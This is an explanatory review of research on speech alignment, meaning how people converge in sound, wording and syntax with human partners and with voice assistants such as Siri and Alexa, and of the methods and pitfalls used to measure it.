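# Speech alignment with conversational agents: whether people take on a machine's voice and phrasing, and what this means for children

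## What is speech alignment, and how is it measured?

Speech alignment is the tendency of people in conversation to become more like each other in how they sound, which words they choose and how they build their sentences. Linguists have studied it between human speakers since the 1970s, also calling it convergence, entrainment or accommodation. In the early 2000s, a smaller group of researchers began looking for it between people and conversational agents. These are programs that hold a conversation, including voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, chatbots, social robots and talking toys. Researchers have also become interested in children, because many now talk to such machines while still learning to talk to people.

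An ordinary exchange shows most of what speech alignment covers. A removal man with a low, slow voice asks a customer, "Is it the grey couch you want moved first?" The customer has always said "sofa", and a minute earlier she was talking quickly and at a rather high pitch on the phone. She answers, "No, it's the green couch I want moved first." Her pitch has dropped a little towards his, and she is speaking more slowly. She has also used his word, "couch", and copied his sentence structure, though she could have said "start with the green one".

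### The levels of alignment

Researchers sort these changes by level. Phonetic alignment is alignment in sound, including pitch, speaking rate, loudness and the pronunciation of individual vowels and consonants. Lexical alignment means using the partner's word when another would do, as with the couch. Syntactic alignment means reusing the partner's sentence pattern. Sanker (2015), in *Comparison of Phonetic Convergence in Multiple Measures*, lists earlier findings at all of these levels and also on the timing of turns and pauses.

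The sound measures include pitch, vowel formants and voice onset time. Pitch is how we hear the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. Vowel formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth, which shift as the tongue and lips move and make "ee" sound different from "ah". Voice onset time is the delay between the release of a consonant such as *p* and the start of vocal-fold vibration. In English, a small puff of air fills that delay in "pint", but "beer" has no such puff. Babel (Acoustics Today, 2011) describes an experiment in which the linguist Kuniko Nielsen digitally lengthened the puff in recordings of words beginning with *p*. People who heard the recordings lengthened their own puffs, including in words like "canoe", which begin with a different consonant.

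A speaker can align at one level but not another, and on one feature of sound but not another. Pardo (2006) points out that two talkers who settle on the same word for an ambiguous figure match in vocabulary, but their pronunciations of it are unlikely to match acoustically. In *Phonetic accommodation to natural and synthetic voices*, Gessinger, Raveh and colleagues (2021) had German speakers repeat short sentences and measured several features of their pronunciation. Individuals aligned on some features and did not change on others. In rare cases they diverged, moving away from the voice they were hearing. A person's response on one feature did not predict their response on another, so a claim that someone "aligned" means little unless it names the feature.

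### Three things that look like alignment

Deliberate mimicry is the most obvious of them. A comedian doing an impression is trying to sound like someone else, whereas the customer with the sofa only wanted it moved. Dufour and Nguyen (2013), in *How much imitation is there in a shadowing task?*, compared the two directly. Their participants came from the south of France, where speakers usually end *soirée* and *projet* with the same vowel. They heard a woman who used two different vowels, as in Standard French. Dufour and Nguyen asked some participants to repeat her words naturally and others to imitate her pronunciation. According to Gessinger and colleagues, both groups shifted towards her pronunciation, and the imitators shifted further. Among those who repeated the words naturally, the shift appeared only in words they had not already met in a pre-test.

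Device-directed speech causes more trouble in research on machines. It is the louder, slower or higher-pitched way people often speak to a device so as to be understood, regardless of how the device itself sounds. Raveh (2021), in the thesis *Vocal Accommodation in Human-Computer Interaction*, observes that users have grown used to adjusting their style for computers because computers have difficulty processing speech. Suppose a man slows down when he talks to an assistant that happens to talk slowly. He may be aligning, or he may be making himself clear, and a single recording is not enough to tell which. Researchers could find out by making the assistant talk faster, since he would speed up if he were aligning but stay slow if he only wanted to be understood. The two can also occur together. Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with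 a Digital Agent*, cite an earlier experiment with Alexa in which people aligned with the assistant from turn to turn and also spoke more slowly and carefully overall.

Lexical alignment requires a choice between words, so learning a new word does not count as alignment. A child who hears "nebula" from a smart speaker and uses it at dinner has gained a word, but she did not choose it over another she knew.

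### The shadowing task

Most of the evidence on sound comes from the shadowing task, a simple laboratory procedure in which participants hear a word and immediately say it aloud. *Age- and Gender-Related Differences in Speech Alignment Toward Humans and Voice-AI* (Zellou, Cohn and Ferenc Segedin, 2021) reports a typical example with 46 participants. They first read twelve uncommon one-syllable words, such as "wren" and "chime", from a screen, twice each. These readings are the baseline, a record of how each person speaks before hearing anyone else. Participants then heard the words spoken by two humans and two of Apple's Siri voices. These four voices are the model talkers, which participants may come to resemble. Participants repeated each word after each voice twice, for 96 shadowed words in all.

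People tend to pronounce unfamiliar words with special care the first time they read them, so Zellou and colleagues used the second baseline reading for comparison. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr (2022) did the same in *Phonetic imitation of the acoustic realization of stress in Spanish*. They also gave each participant only one model talker, because a person who has already shadowed one voice may carry some of it into the next and no longer has a clean baseline. They recorded the word list again at the end so they could check whether any change lasted after the voice stopped.

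The task is artificial, since nobody is conversing and the participant has no reason to please a recording. But the experimenter knows exactly what the participant heard, and only the participant's speech can change, whereas in a conversation both speakers may change how they talk at the same time.

### Judging by ear: the AXB test

One way to measure alignment is to ask listeners who took no part in the task whether a participant's "wren" sounds more like Siri's when said after Siri than when read off a screen. In an AXB test, a listener hears three recordings of the same word in a row. The middle one, X, is the model talker. The outer two, A and B, are both the participant, one from the baseline and one from the shadowing, and the experimenter varies which comes first. The listener then says whether the first or the third recording sounds more like the middle one. If the participant did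 not change at all, the listener can only guess and will pick the shadowed word about half of the time. The chance level is therefore 50%, and anything reliably above it counts as evidence of alignment.

The scores are low. In a study by Zellou and colleagues, 166 listeners chose the shadowed word 53% of the time across all four voices. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr found a score of 53.7% for Spanish speakers shadowing other Spanish speakers. They report that scores in earlier work are usually between 51% and 58%, with an average of 56% in one survey of the field.

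It is easy to misread such a number. A score of 53% does not mean that participants moved 53% of the way to the voice, or that 53% of them aligned. It means that in every 100 trials listeners picked the shadowed word three times more often than coin-tossing would lead one to expect. A rough calculation gives a feel for the size. Suppose listeners really hear a resemblance in some share of trials and guess in the rest. A share of 6% then produces the score, since 6 plus half of the remaining 94 makes 53. For the survey average of 56% the share is 12%. (In reality some shadowed words move away from the model and drag the score down, so these are net figures.)

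Random variation would hide an effect of that size in a hundred trials, but researchers can detect it because they collect thousands. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr analysed 10,959 judgements. With that many, chance alone would typically shift the score by about half a percentage point, and they observed a shift of 3.7 points. So the change usually found in AXB tests is fairly certain to exist, though a listener would miss it most of the time.

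Listeners' own habits also affect the results. Walker and Campbell-Kibler (2015), in *Repeat what after whom?*, found that the order of the recordings influenced listeners' choices more clearly than anything the speakers had done. Balancing the order across trials keeps this from biasing the average, but the order effect still adds noise. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr noticed in a pilot that some listeners were comparing A with B and forgetting about X, so they switched to a variant that plays two pairs, the model with one recording and then the model with the other.

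An AXB score also doesn't show which property of the speech listeners based their judgments on. Pitch is a strong candidate. *Speaking to a common tune* describes an earlier experiment in which listeners became worse at picking out the shadowed word when researchers made the pitch identical across all three recordings. To find out which properties changed, and by how much, researchers have to measure them directly.

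### Measuring the distance

The usual acoustic measure is the difference in distance. The researcher picks one property, say the length of a vowel, and measures it in the baseline, in the model talker's recording and in the shadowed word. The score is

|baseline − model| − |shadowed − model|

where the vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, whichever of the two values is larger. The formula takes the gap before exposure and subtracts the gap during it. A positive result means that the gap shrank, which is alignment, and a negative one means that it grew, which is divergence.

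In an invented example, a woman's vowel lasts 140 milliseconds in her baseline, and the synthetic voice's lasts 180. When she shadows the voice, her vowel lasts 150. The gap has shrunk from 40 milliseconds to 30, so her score is 10, a quarter of the original gap. Changes in real data are often smaller and much more scattered. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr measured the difference in length between the two vowels of Spanish words. The average score was about 6 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 30, so the gap must have widened for a large share of individual words.

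Unlike the listening test, this method shows what changed and by how much. But with this method the researcher has to guess in advance which property to measure, and may pick one that participants ignored. A measured shift of 6 milliseconds may also be too small for any listener to notice. Many researchers now use both methods and check which of the measured changes explain the listeners' choices.

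### Where the distance score goes wrong

The difference-in-distance measure has a flaw that affects much published work. Cohen Priva and Sanker (2019) described it in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*, and MacLeod (2021) examined it further in *Problems in the difference-in-distance measure of phonetic imitation*. A few more invented speakers, who all hear the same 180-millisecond vowel, illustrate the flaw.

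| What the speaker does | Baseline (ms) | Shadowed (ms) | Score (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a quarter of the way | 140 | 150 | 10 |
| Starts close and moves all the way | 175 | 180 | 5 |
| Overshoots the model | 140 | 220 | 0 |
| Starts at the model's value and varies at random | 180 | 172 | −8 |
| Reads the baseline unusually fast, then speaks normally | 120 | 140 | 20 |

The speaker who matched the voice perfectly scores half as much as the one who moved a quarter of the way toward it, because she had less room to move. The speaker who changed most scores zero. The highest score goes to a speaker who wasn't influenced by the voice. He happened to rush his baseline reading, and returning to his usual pace brought him closer to the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. When a speaker starts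 close to the model, though, random variation can only look like divergence.

To measure how much this distorts results, Cohen Priva and Sanker simulated an experiment 10,000 times, each time with 50 pairs of speakers who did not influence each other. In 70.8% of the runs, the distance score produced a statistically significant but false finding that speakers who started further from their partner aligned more.

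*Spontaneous Imitation of English Sibilants by Native and Non-native Speakers* (Hauser, Graham and Zhang, 2023) provides a real example. The researchers played twelve women English words with the hiss of the *s* raised in frequency, and compared how the women said *s* before and after. By the distance score, the native speakers of Vietnamese aligned significantly more than the monolingual English speakers. But the Vietnamese speakers' *s* had started nearly 4,000 hertz below the model's, and the English speakers' only about 2,900. When the researchers took the starting points into account, the difference between the groups disappeared. With only two Vietnamese speakers, the study is weak evidence about Vietnamese speakers in general, but it clearly demonstrates the flaw in the distance score.

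The remedy that these researchers favour is called linear combination. It drops distances altogether and models the shadowed value as a mixture:

shadowed = *a* + *b* × baseline + *c* × model + random variation

Here *a* is a constant, *b* shows how far people stick to their own way of speaking, and *c* shows how far the model talker influences them. If *c* is reliably above zero, the group aligned. The woman in the first example fits a mixture of three-quarters her own speech and one-quarter the voice's, since 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 180 = 150. Because the equation has a separate term for random variation, that variation is no longer mistaken for alignment. In Cohen Priva and Sanker's simulations, this method produced the false link with starting distance in 2.5% of runs, the rate expected by chance. When MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr applied it to their Spanish recordings, the results still showed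 alignment on pitch, length and loudness, and participants who started further away did not align more.

Linear combination describes a group or a speaker over many words, so it cannot give a score for a single word. MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr needed word-by-word scores to compare with their listeners' judgements and knew of no alternative, so they kept using the distance score for that comparison. Other precautions, such as a longer baseline or a warm-up reading before it, also help. Cohen Priva and Sanker expect the AXB test to avoid most of the problem, because listeners judge many features at once and a speaker is rarely far from the model on all of them.

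Despite this flaw, an overall finding that people aligned somewhat can still hold in a study that used the distance score. Comparisons between groups or voices are more likely to be wrong when the starting distances differ. Such comparisons are common in research on machines. For instance, a child's pitch is usually further from an adult-sounding assistant's than a woman's is, and that alone could make children seem to align more.

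### Turn by turn, or over a whole conversation

Studies of free conversation often have no baseline, because the speakers don't read a word list first. Researchers instead look at how the difference between two speakers changes over time. In local alignment, speakers match each other from turn to turn. For example, one gets louder and the other answers more loudly, and a minute later both are quiet again. In global alignment, the difference between them narrows as the session goes on. A pair can show a lot of local alignment and still be as far apart at the end as they were at the start.

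To test for local alignment, *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) compares the pitch and loudness of one speaker's turn with those of the partner's next turn, and with those of a random partner turn from elsewhere in the conversation. If the neighbouring turns are more alike than the random ones, the speakers are aligning with each other. For global alignment, *Articulatory Entrainment and Coordination Complexity in Spontaneous Autistic and Non-autistic Dialogue* (2026) compares the first half of a conversation with the second. It calculates how far each speaker moved towards the other, then expresses the total as a share of the initial gap between them.

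Mehlman and colleagues tested for both in groups of people talking with an animated alien. Within a turn, the adults matched one another on nearly every feature, but between the first five turns and the last five, they became more alike in very little besides average pitch. The researchers suspect they started recording too late, since the participants had already spent about ten minutes together hearing about the study and signing forms. *Measuring phonetic convergence in speech production* (Pardo, 2013) describes a design that avoids this problem. Strangers recorded the names of landmarks before they met, used the same names while guiding each other around a map, and recorded them again afterwards. Listeners in an AXB test heard alignment that grew during the conversation and was still there at the end.

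Two people's speech may also grow more alike without either influencing the other, for example because both relax as a task becomes familiar. Researchers can check for this by comparing real partners with invented pairs. Babel's article in Acoustics Today describes an analysis of the television host Larry King and twenty-five of his guests. Voices from the same interview matched more closely than voices paired from different interviews.

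### Scripted assistants and newer chatbots

When the partner is a machine, it also matters whether it can change how it speaks during the conversation. Older voice assistants match a request to one of a fixed set of tasks and read out a prepared answer. Raveh noted in 2021 that such systems spoke in exactly the same manner to every user. Mehlman and colleagues' alien was scripted too, with a hidden operator choosing its lines from a prepared tree. A voice chatbot built on a language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can repeat the user's own words, and some of these systems can also vary their tone and pace. If a person and a fixed recording come to sound more alike, the person must have changed. With a chatbot, the machine may have changed, so a researcher who wants to know what the person did has to measure each side's change separately, as with two humans.

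## Why do people align, and is it unconscious?

Whether people have reason to align with a machine depends on why they align with each other. If hearing a word is enough to change how we say it, a machine's voice should affect us as much as a person's. If people align to be friendly, it is less obvious why they would do it with a machine. And if they copy a partner's wording to be understood, they might do it more with a machine than with a friend.

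### Alignment as a by-product of hearing

The psychologist Stephen Goldinger proposed in 1998 that alignment comes from the way we remember words. In his theory, each time we hear a word such as "pint", we store a trace of that occasion, including details of the voice, rather than relying on a single standard pronunciation. When we hear the word again, similar traces become active and blend, and the blend guides how we say the word next. The blend includes the trace we have just stored, so our pronunciation shifts slightly towards the last speaker's.

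The theory implies that rare words should shift more. Suppose a woman has heard a rare word beginning with *p* nine times, with a puff of air averaging 60 milliseconds, and now hears it with a puff of 100. The average of all ten is 64. If she had heard the word 999 times before, the new average would be 60.04. This example uses a plain average, whereas Goldinger's model gives more weight to traces that resemble the word just heard. Goldinger found that people imitated rare words more strongly than common ones. They also imitated a word more if they had heard it several times before repeating it.

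In *Imitating Siri*, Cohn, Ferenc Segedin and Zellou (2019) chose rare words to make alignment more likely. Experiments with words like "wren" and "chime" may therefore overstate how much people align with an assistant that mostly uses common words.

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, also psychologists, proposed a broader theory called interactive alignment in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004). It rests on the idea that we use the same mental representations to understand and produce language. When the removal man says "couch", the word becomes active in the customer's mind. It is still active when she answers, so it comes to her more easily than "sofa", an effect psychologists call priming.

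Priming at one level can strengthen priming at another. *Why is conversation so easy?* (Garrod and Pickering, 2004) describes an experiment on the unusual phrase "the sheep that is red". People were more likely to use it after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because "sheep" is closer in meaning to "goat" than to "door". Eventually, people in a conversation come to picture the situation in the same way. In a maze game, for example, some pairs of players ended up calling one shape a "right indicator", and both knew what it meant.

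Pickering and Garrod argue that partners need to work out what is in each other's minds only when priming fails to keep them aligned. If they are right, whether a partner has a mind should make little difference to alignment. Brennan and Metzing (2004) replied that the theory leaves out evidence that speakers adapt to their particular partner.

### Alignment as a social signal

Communication Accommodation Theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that people make their speech more like a partner's to reduce the social distance between them, and less like it to mark that distance. The theory explains divergence much more easily than priming does, because on the priming account hearing a form should only make it easier to use. *On phonetic convergence during conversational interaction* (Pardo, 2006) cites interview studies by Giles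 and Richard Bourhis that fit the theory. In these studies, speakers strengthened or toned down their regional accents depending on the attitude the interviewer had expressed towards such accents.

The theory's implications for machines depend on whether people feel any social distance from them. Cohn and colleagues reason that speakers who align to get closer to other humans should align less with a device. But in the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other when they detect signs of humanity in a computer. They called this idea "computers are social actors". A voice assistant has many such signs, including a name, an apparent gender and speech itself.

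The hypothesis implies that habits from human conversation should carry over to machines, but it doesn't explain why people align in the first place. If people align more with men's voices than with women's, for example, they should also align more with a male Siri than with a female one. They might show this pattern and still align less with both Siri voices than with humans. Some would count that result for the hypothesis and others against it, so researchers need to decide in advance whether they are testing for the same pattern of alignment or also for the same amount.

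Even a matching pattern would not settle the question, because people could align more with one synthetic voice than another just because it is more distinctive or easier to hear. Researchers could play the same recording to two groups and tell only one that it comes from a machine, which would separate the effect of people's beliefs about a voice from the effect of its sound.

### Alignment as a way to be understood

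The customer in the earlier example may have said "couch" for a practical reason, since the removal man had just used the word and she could be sure he knew it. On this functional view, people adopt a partner's forms to avoid misunderstanding, so they should do it most with a partner who seems likely to misunderstand. For many people, that means a computer. Holly Branigan and colleagues tested this idea by changing what people believed about a computer partner's abilities.

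The functional view explains alignment in words and grammar better than alignment in sound. A user who repeats an assistant's own name for a playlist is more likely to get the right music, but it is hard to see how copying the assistant's pitch would help. Alignment might instead help people understand the speaker they are imitating, a suggestion the Acoustical Society of America published in a summary for general readers. If so, people should align more with voices unlike their own, because those are harder to follow. An odd-sounding synthetic voice would then produce more alignment than a natural one, whereas we would expect the opposite if people aligned to be friendly.

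Several of these processes may operate in the same speaker. *Social and Functional Pressures in Vocal Alignment* describes an experiment that varied how expressively a partner replied and whether the reply was correct. The two factors affected alignment differently for human and artificial partners.

### Do people align more with some partners than others?

Alignment seems to be more than a reflex. Studies of human partners have repeatedly found that it depends on who the partner is or what the speaker thinks of them, though the findings differ in their details.

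Laura Namy, Lynne Nygaard and Denise Sauerteig tried to study alignment with most of the social element removed. *Pair keeps ears open for vocal accomodation* (Robertson, 2002) reports that men and women read a list of words and then shadowed recordings of two men and two women over headphones. Other listeners judged the results and heard more alignment from women than from men, and more towards the male voices. Namy and Nygaard thought perception was a better explanation than a wish for approval, since the task involved nobody who could give it. In an earlier study by Nygaard, women had identified speakers of both sexes well, whereas men had been better with male speakers. Women might align more because they hear more of what makes a voice distinctive.

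But the study used only two voices of each sex, and Babel pointed out in Acoustics Today that the women aligned mainly with one of the male voices. The result may reflect something about that man rather than men's voices in general.

Pardo found the opposite in conversation. In her map experiment, which paired strangers of the same sex, listeners heard alignment in 68% of trials for men and 55% for women. Alignment also depended on the partners' roles. Among women, only the person giving directions shifted her speech towards her partner's. Among men, the person following directions shifted more than the person giving them. Pardo concluded that automatic priming could not fully explain alignment, because no theory of priming explained why it would depend on sex or role.

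Only three pairs of men and three pairs of women took part, however, so one unusual pair could have produced much of the difference. Pardo's statistical tests treated the 30 listeners as the sample, so they show that other listeners would probably hear the same difference in these twelve speakers, but not that another twelve speakers would behave the same way.

Babel (2009), in *Phonetic and Social Selectivity in Speech Accommodation*, looked at attitudes more directly. Californian participants repeated 50 rare words after one of two recorded men, one Black and one White. Some saw a photograph of the man and afterwards rated his attractiveness from 1 to 10. All participants also took an implicit association test, a computer task that infers racial bias from how quickly people sort names and words.

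Women moved their vowels further towards a man they had rated as attractive. Men moved theirs less towards either speaker if they had rated him as attractive. Babel called the men's result very strange and suspected that male students, surprised by the question, had not given honest ratings. A colleague of hers suggested that men distance themselves from attractive rivals. Either explanation might be right, but both were proposed after the result was known. The ratings accounted for no more than 9% of the variation in how far people moved any one vowel, and women moved one vowel further towards the Black speaker's when they found him unattractive.

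The evidence on racial bias is weaker. Participants with less bias in favour of White people tended to align more with the Black speaker, but only when Babel analysed the vowels separately. That analysis counted each spoken word as independent evidence although each participant had only one bias score, which makes the result look more certain than it is. She also used the difference-in-distance measure, which has the flaws described earlier.

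In Babel's study, men and women aligned to the same degree overall. Women therefore aligned more in one of these three studies, men in another and neither in the third, so gender alone looks like a poor guide to who will align. The evidence that alignment depends on the partner is stronger than the evidence for any particular preference. It suggests that alignment isn't purely a reflex, though priming could still play a part. Garrod and Pickering themselves accept that people must be paying attention to align, and that their goals can strengthen or suppress alignment.

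### What "unconscious" means

Researchers often describe alignment as unconscious. Zellou and colleagues define it as something talkers do "subconsciously", and Garrod and Pickering call it "largely unconscious". But the word can mean several things. In 1994 the psychologist John Bargh distinguished between awareness (whether people know they are doing something), intention (whether they mean to), efficiency (whether it takes little effort) and control (whether they could stop). A behaviour can be unconscious in some of these senses but not others. A man tapping his foot to music may not have noticed or intended it, yet he can stop if asked.

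There is reasonable evidence that people can align without intending to. In a typical shadowing task, the researcher only asks participants to repeat words, and they align anyway. Some participants may guess that the researcher wants them to copy the voice, but this seems unlikely to explain every result.

People can deliberately increase their alignment. Delaney, Savji and Babel (2010), in *An Acoustic and Auditory Comparison of Implicit and Explicit Phonetic Imitation*, asked one group to imitate a man's words and another to repeat them naturally. The two groups' vowels shifted in much the same way, with one vowel as the main exception. But listeners thought the group told to imitate the man sounded more like him, so those speakers had presumably changed something besides their vowels.

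The evidence that people align unconsciously is weaker than the confident claims suggest. Delaney and colleagues state that people who align spontaneously are unaware of it, but their procedure did not include asking participants. Babel inferred this lack of awareness because her participants mainly shifted the vowels of words like "cat" and "cot" and left others almost unchanged, and she found it hard to imagine groups of people doing that on purpose. But people who imitated deliberately in the later experiment favoured some vowels over others in much the same way, so a selective pattern cannot show that people are unaware of imitating.

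The small size of the effect is a better argument that people align without noticing. If listeners with headphones and nothing else to do miss most of these changes, a speaker in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to notice them in her own voice. It is therefore very plausible, though still an inference, that speakers are unaware of small changes in sound. The argument applies much less to words, because the customer can hear that she has said "couch", even if she never thinks about why.

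People could align more with attractive or likeable partners without knowing it, because someone can know that she likes a voice without knowing that her vowels have moved. Attention could be the link. She listens more closely to a voice she likes and takes in more of its detail, and some of that detail turns up in her own speech without any decision on her part. Krauss and Pardo (2004), in *Is Alignment Always the Result of Automatic Priming?*, argue for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully conscious or deliberate.

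Researchers could test for awareness without much difficulty by asking participants straight after the task whether they had noticed any change in their speech, starting with open questions so as not to suggest the answer. Because people forget, or don't like to admit to copying, researchers could also play them pairs of their own recordings, one made before hearing the voice and one after, and ask which came after. If participants who could only guess had aligned as much as everyone else, alignment would not depend on awareness. Testing whether people can control alignment would require a separate experiment, in which participants know about the effect and try to resist it.

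### What to expect with a machine

The theories also differ on how long alignment should last. If it comes from memory traces, it should outlast the conversation but weaken as new voices add their own traces. If it comes from priming, it should be strongest while the partner's words are still active, and Garrod and Pickering describe the private phrases that partners develop as lasting only for that interaction. If people align to be friendly or to be understood, they have little reason to continue once the partner has gone.

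Results with humans differ on how long imitation lasts. Goldinger found that shadowed words no longer sounded like imitations if people waited three seconds before speaking. Pardo's listeners, however, chose the recordings made just after the conversation over those made before it 62% of the time. A long conversation may have a more lasting effect than a single word heard over headphones. Both partners may also have become used to the landmark names and started saying them in a similarly casual way, since the earlier recordings were at least a week old.

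The predictions below follow from each explanation taken alone. Accommodation theory has two rows because its predictions depend on whether people treat machines as social partners.

| Explanation | Who should align more? | With which voice? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traces | People who have heard the voice a lot, especially on rare words | Human and synthetic equally, given equal exposure | Until other voices dilute the traces |
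| Interactive alignment | People who are paying attention | Human and synthetic equally | Mainly during the conversation |
| Accommodation, machine not a social partner | People who want to be closer to their partner | Human more than synthetic | While the relationship matters |
| Accommodation, machine a social partner | The same people as with humans | Synthetic voices of the kinds they favour in humans | As long as with a human partner |
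| Being understood | People who doubt that their partner will understand | The partner who seems less capable, often the machine | Until they trust the partner to understand, or change partners |

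## Do adults take on the sound of a synthetic voice?

In laboratory tasks, adults usually take on the sound of a synthetic voice, but only slightly. It is much harder to tell whether they do this less than with a human voice, because many of the experiments are small and some contradict each other.

Linda Bell and colleagues reported in 2003 that people talking to an animated character followed the speed of its speech. Noriko Suzuki and Yasuhiro Katagiri reported in 2007 that people also followed the loudness of a computer voice. These early results are now mainly of historical interest, because synthetic voices then sounded far more mechanical than today's and few people had talked to one.

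### Shadowing Siri

In the shadowing experiment described earlier, Zellou and colleagues tested whether older and younger people respond differently to Siri. Of their 46 speakers, 22 were aged 53 to 81 and 24 were aged 18 to 39. To make clear which voices were machines, the researchers gave the two Siri voices the names "Siri" and "Alex" and pictures of iPhones, and the two human voices the names "Melissa" and "Carl" and stock photographs. They excluded four people with hearing problems and a man who had mispronounced too many words. Six to eight judges heard each of the remaining 41 speakers in the AXB test.

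The overall score of 53% is only slightly above chance, but it is very unlikely to be luck. The judges made about 16,000 choices in total, and the result was still more than three standard errors above chance after the researchers accounted for repeated speakers, words and judges.

The 53% covers human and Siri voices together, so it doesn't show by itself that anyone aligned with Siri. In this experiment, the evidence that people align with Siri comes from the 21 women, who aligned with the Siri voices about as much as with the human ones. Men aligned with the human voices, but the judges heard no alignment from them towards Siri.

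Age also mattered, but only in combination with the gender of the voice. Older adults aligned more with the female voices than with the male ones, whether human or Siri. Younger adults aligned most with Carl, and equally with the two Siri voices.

Older adults did not find Siri more human than younger adults did. Zellou and colleagues had expected that they would, because they could compare it with the much cruder synthetic voices of their youth. Of the 33 participants who answered a question about this, 27 said that the assistant they knew did not sound like a real person, and both age groups gave similar reasons. People did not simply align with voices of their own age either. Eighteen students guessed that the human voices belonged to people in their twenties and the Siri voices to people of 45 or more, yet the older adults did not align more with Siri. Older adults who regularly used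 an assistant aligned about as much as those who never did, but that comparison included only 19 people and could easily have missed a modest difference.

There was only one voice of each kind, so "younger adults align more with men" really means that they aligned more with Carl.

### Do people align less with Siri than with a human?

*Imitating Siri*, a study by Cohn and colleagues at the same laboratory two years earlier, used the same twelve words and a similar procedure. Its 30 judges heard less alignment with the Siri voices than with the human voices, and none with the female Siri voice.

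But only ten people did the shadowing, and the statistical analysis, like the one in Pardo's map experiment, allowed for differences between judges but not between speakers. The later experiment had four times as many speakers and allowed for differences between them. It found an overall gap between human and Siri voices, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about nine times in a hundred. The evidence that people align less with Siri is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019, except perhaps for men.

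Cohn and colleagues pointed out that even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because Siri differs from Melissa both in being a machine and in sounding like one.

### Changing the label and keeping the voice

Zellou and Cohn (2020), in *Top-down effect of apparent humanness on vocal alignment*, separated the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of believing it is human by giving the same recordings different labels. Of the 92 students who took part, 53 heard four human voices and 39 heard four synthetic voices made by Amazon. The researchers told every student that two of the voices were people and two were devices, and showed matching photographs of people or Amazon Echo speakers. The pairings varied, so the same voice was presented as a person to some students and as a device to others. Each student repeated 240 words after hearing them, and the researchers measured vowel length.

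The researchers chose vowel length partly because an earlier study by Snyder and colleagues had found that people aligned more with humans than with Siri on this measure. This time, alignment did not differ reliably between synthetic and human voices, but it did depend on the label. Students aligned most with synthetic voices they believed to be devices, and less with the same voices when they came with a human face. They aligned least with human voices labeled as human, and more when those voices were labeled as devices.

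Zellou and Cohn discuss this in terms of whether the label was true or false. A simpler description of the same figures is that people aligned more with either kind of voice when they thought it was a machine. That fits the idea that people align to be understood. But the effect was tiny. By the published coefficients, the label changed the alignment score by less than two milliseconds, or roughly a hundredth of the length of an ordinary stressed vowel. The researchers used the difference-in-distance score, but its usual flaw is less of a worry here because every voice appeared under both labels, so the starting distances should have balanced out.

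*Comparing alignment toward American, British, and Indian English text-to-speech (TTS) voices* (2023), published three years later, found the reverse in a task closer to conversation. A synthetic voice asked, for example, "The word, peak, is what number on your list?", and the participant replied with a full sentence containing the word. The six voices, two for each accent, were all female. One group saw pictures of devices, and the other saw pictures of people. (The paper reports 46 participants in the abstract and 60 in the methods section, all women.) Judges in an AXB test heard more alignment from the group who saw people.

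The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why they disagree. The students in 2020 met supposed humans and supposed devices in the same session, which may have made the contrast more obvious. They also repeated single words, whereas the later participants had a partner who seemed to need an answer. The label might affect vowel length differently from the overall sound of a word. One of the results may also be due to chance. In the 2023 experiment, different people saw the human and device pictures, so a few strong imitators in one group could have produced the difference. The two experiments suggest that the label has a small effect at most, and its direction is unclear.

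Participants also aligned more with the Indian English voices, which they liked best. They rated the American voices as less human-like and diverged from them, even though the accent was their own. The researchers attribute this to social attitudes, and they may be right. But they had also picked words that Indian speakers pronounce very differently from Americans, so participants had more room to shift towards the Indian voices, and judges could hear those shifts more easily. We can't tell from this experiment whether liking or the difference in pronunciation mattered.

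### Giving the voice a body

If people align more with partners who seem human, a human-looking machine should produce more alignment than an ordinary speaker. *Embodiment and gender interact in alignment to TTS voices* (Cohn, Jonell and colleagues, 2020) had ten adults shadow the same two Amazon voices from three devices. These were an Amazon Echo, which is a cylindrical speaker, Nao, a small robot with a head and limbs, and Furhat, a robot bust with a moving human face projected onto it. Because the recordings were identical, any difference had to come from the device or from how people saw it.

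Overall, the 51 judges heard no reliable difference in how much speakers aligned with the three devices, though alignment with the Echo was slightly lower, at the edge of statistical significance. Women aligned more with the female voice when it came from Furhat, and men aligned more with the male voice when it came from either robot than when it came from the Echo. But with five women and five men, one or two unusual speakers could account for these differences.

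Participants rated the voices as friendlier when they came from Furhat, but not as more human-like. This is another reason for caution, because we can't learn much from the experiment about how apparent humanness affects alignment if Furhat didn't make the voices seem more human.

### Male and female voices

In both experiments with ten shadowers, judges heard more alignment with male synthetic voices than with female ones. Researchers have found the same pattern in some studies of human voices. Cohn and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that people carry social habits over to machines.

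Later results fit this pattern less well. The younger adults in the 2021 Siri experiment preferred the male voice only when it was human, and the older adults preferred female voices of both kinds. Both ten-person experiments also used only one male and one female synthetic voice. An apparent effect of gender may therefore come from the two voices the researchers chose, as it may have with Carl. To learn whether gender matters, researchers would need to sample many male and female voices, just as they sample many participants.

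The speaker's gender does not reliably predict alignment either. Men did not audibly align with Siri in a 2021 study, but in a 2019 study by Cohn and Zellou they aligned more than women with an emotionally expressive Alexa. When the same laboratory studied expressive speech again two years later, women changed their pitch more than men did.

### An excited Alexa

That later study, *Prosodic alignment toward emotionally expressive speech* (Cohn, Predeck and colleagues, 2021), offers some of the clearest evidence that people follow the sound of a synthetic voice. Amazon lets developers make Alexa say certain interjections, such as "awesome" and "yum", either flatly or with enthusiasm. The researchers took 18 cheerful words in both versions, recorded a woman saying the same words flatly and enthusiastically in her own way, and asked 66 students to repeat them all. They compared each student's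 repetitions with that student's own average from before hearing either voice, which avoids the distance score.

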